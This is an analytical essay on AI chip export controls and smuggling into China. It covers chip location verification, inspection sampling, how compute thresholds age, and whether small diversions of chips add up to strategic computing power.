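The time a chip takes to reply to a message can show roughly how far away it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce. Given the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 200 km away. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The method can't locate a disconnected chip, but a missing reply would be a reason to investigate.

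An inspector's visit costs about the same for ten servers as for a hundred, so inspections cost more per chip at small sites. Owners' statements are cheap, but a smuggler can lie in them. Signals cost little per chip and work equally well for one server or a thousand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

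Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out two weaknesses in the March text. It calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give an owner time to move chips in or out before inspectors arrive. Its deadlines are also long. It allows a year for the basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025, and stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. If the final bill keeps the one-year deadline, chips could leave the United States without any mechanism until December 2027, and the requirement would do little about chips already in China.

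### Limits meant to prevent dangerous training

An agreement to prevent dangerous training has to cover every country, including the United States, and it fails if even one hidden project succeeds. Under MIRI's draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers. In 100 days they can perform 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. They would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

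A limit this low leaves a wide margin for error, but it requires governments to track an enormous number of small installations. How hard this is depends on how inspectors look for violations.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights came from training runs the owner had declared. They wouldn't have to examine every chip, because a large run would leave saved weights on many of them.

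A simplified version of the calculation shows how the sample depends on the size of the run. Suppose a country has *N* registered chips, a forbidden run uses *k* of them, and inspectors examine *n* chosen at random. Each offending chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so:

chance of missing the run ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

The table shows how many of a million chips the inspectors need to examine for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that took part. It assumes that every such chip still holds a usable copy of the weights.

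| Chips in the forbidden run | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 29,000 (10^26 FLOP in 100 days) | 79 |
| 1,699 (the US small-order exemption) | 1,350 |
| 16 (MIRI's limit) | 134,000 |

Sampling is very effective against frontier-sized runs and manageable for runs on a couple of thousand chips. At MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to examine more than an eighth of all chips, so they would need continuous monitoring or signals from every chip instead of sampling.

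The calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. Smuggled chips are missing from *N*, so sampling from the register can't find them. Shavit's proposal therefore also includes monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips. The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that such a record could later help governments verify a treaty.

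### How a fixed limit ages

A limit on chips works as a limit on capability only while the computation needed for that capability stays the same. Better algorithms reduce it by a factor of perhaps three to nine a year. Suppose the aim is to keep anyone without permission from training a model that would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The time until an unmonitored cluster can do so in 100 days is:

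years = ln(10^26 ÷ FLOP the cluster performs in 100 days) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

| Cluster | FLOP in 100 days | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5.5 × 10^22 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 200 H100s | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,699 H100s | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

At the central rate, a hundredfold difference between limits therefore makes a difference of only about two and a half years. To keep capability constant at that rate, a limit of 1,699 H100s would have to fall to 283 after one year, 47 after two, and 8 (a single server) after three.

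A rule meant to keep a lead has to loosen over time instead. BIS planned to raise the allowance for approved operators eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, because it expected the frontier to keep advancing. Its control on model weights would also have loosened, because it exempted any model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best openly published one. That threshold would have risen as developers published better models.

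The table's estimates could be wrong in either direction. Some algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, so small clusters may improve more slowly than the average rate implies. Limits on large clusters could also slow the research that produces the gains, since many experiments need a lot of chips. On the other hand, a secret project could train for longer than 100 days, and training for a full year would bring each date in the middle column forward by about nine months.

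A limit written as a number of chips also allows more computing power as chips improve. Sixteen of Nvidia's Rubin chips provide 141 H100e, nearly nine times as much as 16 H100s. Stating the limit in H100-equivalents or TPP fixes this, but doesn't account for better algorithms.

### The debate over Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. On December 5, backslashN called this really bad news for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. The post's main example is Plan A, which would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them would be safe as long as governments monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computation than Plan A was designed for, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner.

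Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A had modeled and that the plan's pause could not last as long. The commenter's reasons were that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that algorithmic advances may be easier to find. The second reason matters more over time because it would raise the yearly gain as well as the starting point.

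Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute a model needs before its more dangerous capabilities appear. By his guesses, a covert project would still need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and the servers would draw about 37 megawatts. That is somewhat more than the small sites OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking in Europe, so the project would be large enough to notice, though much smaller than the gigawatt campuses that attract the most attention.

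The effect on a plan's timetable can be estimated. Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 series was a quarter of his earlier one. If planners had overestimated the compute needed for a dangerous model by the same factor, a hidden cluster would reach that level sooner by:

ln(4) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.8 years

An error of that size would cut the central estimate in the table from 1.6 years to about 10 months with a limit of 1,699 H100s, and from 4.2 years to 3.4 years with MIRI's limit.

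## Whether small diversions matter

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s implies that even two unmonitored servers could be dangerous. In many accounts of chip smuggling, by contrast, a few thousand chips are too few to affect the competition between American and Chinese developers. The Wire China called the roughly 7,000 chips that one ring tried to smuggle a relatively small quantity, because leading companies need hundreds of thousands to train their models.

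Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. What matters strategically is who can train frontier models.
2. Training one takes a very large cluster.
3. The lots that smugglers divert are far smaller than that.
4. The lots do not add up to such a cluster.

### Where the argument comes from

Grunewald and Aird (2023) wrote in *AI chip smuggling into China* that smuggling would reach a strategic scale, and partly void the American controls, at more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations. They chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", but reasoned that it was about how many chips OpenAI was thought to have used for GPT-4 and that it would sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory for the next five years or so. They expected training runs to grow, but thought smuggling could grow too.

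In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, 25,000 H100s can complete a training run of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, four times GPT-4's total. Grunewald and Aird warn that smaller quantities could also do harm, because rogue states and dangerous non-state groups could adapt bought or stolen models with relatively few chips.

In a paper for CSIS, Harithas argued that scattered chips count for little. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but thought the outcome would depend on whether China could concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match American laboratories, not on the totals. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal arsenals.

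Harithas still took chips spread across hundreds of small buyers seriously. He listed smuggled chips among the resources China could combine into a leading cluster in the near term, and thought China might hide such a cluster at an aluminum smelter or another site that already uses a lot of power. His argument makes the total less important but gives governments more reason to watch where the chips end up.

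### Nvidia's "losing proposition"

Nvidia has argued instead that smuggled chips are of little use to whoever gets them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and that the company's systems were too big to smuggle easily, since one weighs nearly two tons (Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Two months later, in response to the *Financial Times* report on smuggled chips, Nvidia said that building data centers from them was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" (Newsio (2025), in *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*). Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that such data centers were a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair them.

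Nvidia has a commercial interest in these claims. It opposes limits on its exports, and Congress has less reason to require tracking if smuggled chips don't work. The company could also face legal trouble if it ignored signs of diversion. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted Huang's denials with several criminal cases and asked what evidence Nvidia's directors had seen to support the denials.

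On December 1, 2026, Huang dropped his earlier denial and accepted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, according to a lawmaker quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later he told senators that Nvidia had developed a technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The claim that smuggled data centers are a losing proposition needs separate testing, because the smuggled chips might not work well.

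The weight of Nvidia's largest systems does little to prevent smuggling. Smugglers reportedly prefer eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks because the servers are easier to move covertly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

Lack of support is a more serious problem. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU during a warranty of about three years, but an owner of smuggled chips has to pay for repairs or buy spares. Repairs are available, though, because China has a thriving trade in fixing banned Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

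Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how many spares a buyer would need. If GPUs and their memory failed as often as they did there, a buyer running 2,400 H100s for 40 days would have about 20 such faults. Even if each one ruined a chip, three spare servers would be enough. At that rate, the buyer would lose about 8 percent of the chips over a full year.

Prices also suggest that buyers find the chips useful. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips cost roughly $1 million in China, nearly double the American list price. Nvidia is right that smuggled computing power is expensive and inconvenient, but buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for hardware they couldn't run.

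### Uses that need few chips

Training frontier models is only one of the strategically important uses of AI chips. It also accounts for a small part of developers' chip use, since OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its 2024 compute budget on final training runs.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialized material, needs very few chips. In May 2025 a research laboratory of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, asked suppliers for sixteen H100 chips. It wanted to use Chinese language models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters in research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis by McFaul and Bresnick from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the request.

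At 40 percent utilization, sixteen H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day. By the rule of 6, fine-tuning the larger model on a billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 18 hours on these chips. Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so the laboratory wouldn't have to steal one.

McFaul and Bresnick found that the Chinese military made hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In other documents, the military asks for systems built on DeepSeek's models, including one for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and another for practicing cyberattacks. The requests don't show that the military received the chips, and the researchers say they can't tell from the documents how widely it uses them. In many of the documents, the military also requires Chinese technology.

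Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. He concluded that the export controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the Chinese military from acquiring restricted Nvidia chips.

C4ADS looked at universities and research institutes, whose 56 restricted chips would fill only seven servers. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, as C4ADS (2026) reports. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives some examples:

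- A state institute for communications technology bought four A100s for a communications management platform. The supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.
- Minzu University, which serves China's ethnic minorities, bought a facial-recognition server for a "smart classroom" project. C4ADS finds this especially worrying because the government has used facial recognition to watch and repress minorities.
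- Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract.

The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which made the chips harder for American regulators to notice. The evidence of harmful use is weaker than the evidence of purchase. The stated purposes are mostly civilian, C4ADS does not identify the chips in the facial-recognition server, and a university's link to the defense industry doesn't show what a particular machine is used for.

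Small buyers also have substitutes. At rated speeds, about 20 Huawei Ascend 910Cs match 16 H100s, and China makes far more 910Cs than a few laboratories need. The procurement records show that some Chinese military units want American chips, although Huang has argued that the military "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. A unit that failed to get them could usually fall back on Chinese chips or a legally imported H20. Intercepting one small lot is therefore likely to delay and inconvenience a military laboratory rather than deny it a capability.

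Inference and experiments use more chips but can be split across small lots of chips. If one copy of a large model needs about 36 chips, a lot of 2,400 can run about 66 copies, and the copies don't have to be in the same building. The same lot could instead run 800 small experiments a day, each using 10^20 FLOP.

The export controls may have restricted China's inference more than its training. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked chips to meet demand. The article also cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies run many data centers badly. Those reports make a general shortage harder to believe, but China could still be short of usable chips if the idle ones are in data centers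 that cannot serve models reliably. Someone who pays double for a smuggled server, by contrast, has a strong reason to keep it in use.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the AI race is increasingly about who can spread the technology through an economy, as well as who has the best model. If so, inference chips matter strategically even if they are never used to train a frontier model.

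### What a few thousand chips can train

One broker on Epoch AI's list, who calls himself William, arranged an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese electrical appliance company. If they were H100s, as Epoch AI's conversion assumes, they could have repeated the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

2,400 chips × 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day = 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP per day

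3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 8.2 × 10^22 ≈ 40 days

The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. DeepSeek's own count of chip-hours implies 46 days, so the estimate is slightly optimistic. Still, the order was larger than the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train the model.

The ring that The Wire China described wanted about three times as many chips. If it had delivered 7,000 H100s to one buyer, those chips could have matched GPT-4's training compute in about 90 days.

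DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 are old models, and training DeepSeek-V3 again would benefit a buyer little because anyone can download it. But the same compute achieves more with newer methods. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP two years after DeepSeek-V3's release would achieve as much as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP did at the time of release. The buyer would need to know the best current methods, and the resulting model would probably still trail the frontier, because developers with more chips can use the same methods.

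Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which more directly challenges the claim that a frontier model takes a very large cluster. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 29,000 H100s, and twelve chip orders the size of William's would supply nearly all of them.

The claim is stronger if it refers to a whole research program. A developer that made one run of 10^26 FLOP a year and, like OpenAI in 2024, spent a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs would need 10^27 FLOP of R&D compute, or about 80,000 H100s running all year. If it spent 23 percent on final runs, as MiniMax did, it would need about 35,000. It would need additional chips to serve users. A few thousand chips therefore can't sustain a frontier developer, but such a developer needs far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that people often cite.

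Chatham House argues against relying on chip controls because algorithms are becoming more efficient, noting that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model. But DeepSeek still trained that model on about two thousand Nvidia chips. If good models need less computation, export controls become less effective overall, but each diverted chip becomes more useful to whoever gets it. There is then less reason to dismiss small diversions.

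### Lots, yearly flow and accumulated stock

Three quantities are easy to confuse. A lot is the group of chips a smuggler sells or moves together. The flow is all the chips that reach China in a year, and the stock is what has built up over several years. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates for the flow and stock. The last column shows the largest training run the chips could complete in 100 days if they were all in one cluster.

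| Quantity | H100e | Share of world's AI compute | Share of AI compute inside China | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William's order | 2,400 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 8 × 10^24 |
| Supermicro case, as alleged | 141,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Flow in 2025 | 480,000 | 2.4% | 24% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 3.3% | 33% | 2.3 × 10^27 |

The shares compare each quantity with the stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e worldwide and 2 million inside China.

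Most known cases are small, as the argument for ignoring them assumes, but the two largest are not. The servers in the Supermicro case could have come close to repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days. They did not all move at once, but even the part that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about 29,000 H100e, would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, could complete such a run in under a month:

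111,000 × 3.42 × 10^19 = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP per day

10^26 ÷ 3.8 × 10^24 ≈ 26 days

A site with that much computing power would be the second largest known in China. Whether the chips went to China is still disputed. After visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, Nvidia said it had found "substantially" all of them, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses (Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Prosecutors' later charges against Shao, who allegedly paid for some of Megaspeed's servers, suggest that chips did go to China.

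Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped get about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and some of these chips may also be counted in Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, 11 times Grunewald and Aird's threshold of 25,000. Even the low end of its range, 110,000, is more than four times the threshold. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird saw only about a 20 percent chance that smugglers would exceed 25,000 chips in 2025, assuming they tried to smuggle on a large scale and governments took no new measures against them. Their 95 percent range ended at 200,000, below the later central estimates of both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk.

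Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that bulk purchases would yield more smuggled chips than small orders. For 2025, they expected cloud companies acting as fronts to smuggle about 14,000 chips through bulk purchases, and shell companies to smuggle about 1,500 through small orders with distributors. The alleged diversions involving the cloud company Megaspeed and the company that bought the Supermicro servers both resemble the bulk-buying method, although each is several times what Grunewald and Aird expected for the whole year.

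Smuggling also looks large compared with legal sales. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, eleven months after the United States decided to allow them. The chips smuggled in 2025 amounted to about 12 times as much, measured in H100e. If the forecasts for China's other sources in 2026 are right, smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad will provide about a third of China's new supply that year.

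A quantity that is small in absolute terms can still be a large share of what the recipient has, as the last row of the table shows. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, so it could have been anything from trivial to one of China's main sources of computing power. Grunewald puts the combined share of smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely at almost half of China's AI compute.

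The same reasoning applies to a single buyer. Sixteen H100s are a negligible share of OpenAI's computing power but could be most of a small laboratory's.

### How small lots can reach one developer

Yearly totals of diverted chips are a poor measure of who can train a large model if hundreds of companies own the chips. Epoch AI's evidence on dealers is consistent with such scattered ownership. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has gathered 100,000 smuggled chips in one cluster, and the largest known site in China runs on Huawei's chips. This is the best support for the claim that small diversions don't add up to a large training cluster.

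A developer could get around scattered ownership by buying from many dealers and installing the chips at one site. Tom's Hardware describes a report that DeepSeek was involved in smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Smugglers reportedly set up data centers outside China, let inspectors check them, then took them apart and shipped the servers into China. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate it.

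A developer could also rent the chips after they reach China. According to Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a leading developer can use chips even when ownership records show them scattered among companies with no obvious use for them.

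China's government could encourage this kind of pooling. Harithas describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share computing power across the country much as a grid shares electricity. The network would suit inference and experiments better than pretraining, which would still require gathering the chips in one place.

### The best case that the US lead is intact

The American advantage in hardware is so large that smuggling barely changes the totals. US cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Colossus 2 alone has more than twice the computing power of all the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The largest American sites are also growing quickly. Smuggled chips cost more, come without support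 and are hard to assemble into one cluster.

Legal renting may reduce the effect further. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad, which American rules generally permit. If enforcement stopped all smuggling, some buyers would rent more chips instead, so China would lose less computing power than the smuggled chips would have provided. Smuggled chips would be harder to replace if Congress required licenses for remote access, as the defense bill would.

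A rough calculation shows how much of the lead smuggling may have cost. Without smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.36 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, and the American cloud companies' 16 million would have been 12 times as much. With Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e, the ratio falls to 8. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the time China needs to catch up with a given American model falls by:

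ln(2.02 ÷ 1.36) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.22 years, or about two and a half months

Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives one to five months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the central estimate rises to about four months. The formula treats each country as a single developer and assumes neither adds chips. It probably overstates the effect if many smuggled chips are idle or scattered, and understates it if a few leading developers have most of them.

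The United States keeps its lead, but whether losing a few months of it matters depends on how long the lead was. AI Frontiers concludes that the United States has a commanding lead in AI hardware, although it also reported in July 2025 that Chinese and American models were fairly evenly matched on benchmarks. A few months are minor compared with a hardware lead that would take years to close, but they matter more if the best Chinese and American models are only several months apart. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial in the race among American developers.

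A more modest version of the argument is that diversion does some harm, but governments should concentrate on the large cases. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in the known allegations. Inspectors are also scarce. In 2021 the US Commerce Department's export officers carried out about 1,000 checks on buyers in 49 countries for all types of controlled goods, according to Grunewald and Aird. If smugglers had moved the 280,000 chips of 2025 ten servers at a time, they would have needed 3,500 lots.

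Large diversions are also easier to spot. According to Grunewald, the roughly $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went to a Bangkok company called OBON. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official could have noticed that mismatch without visiting any sites, but a purchase of ten servers would not create one.

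But smugglers would respond if officials stopped looking at small orders. William's order of 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, which gives the next broker a reason to split an order that size. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling through many small orders would reduce the computing power buyers got per dollar by about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for bulk purchases through a front company. Ignoring small orders would make the first method cheaper just as tighter checks made the second more expensive. Nvidia says even relatively small exporters and shipments receive thorough review (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). Automatic location checks on every exported chip would make small shipments easier to review.
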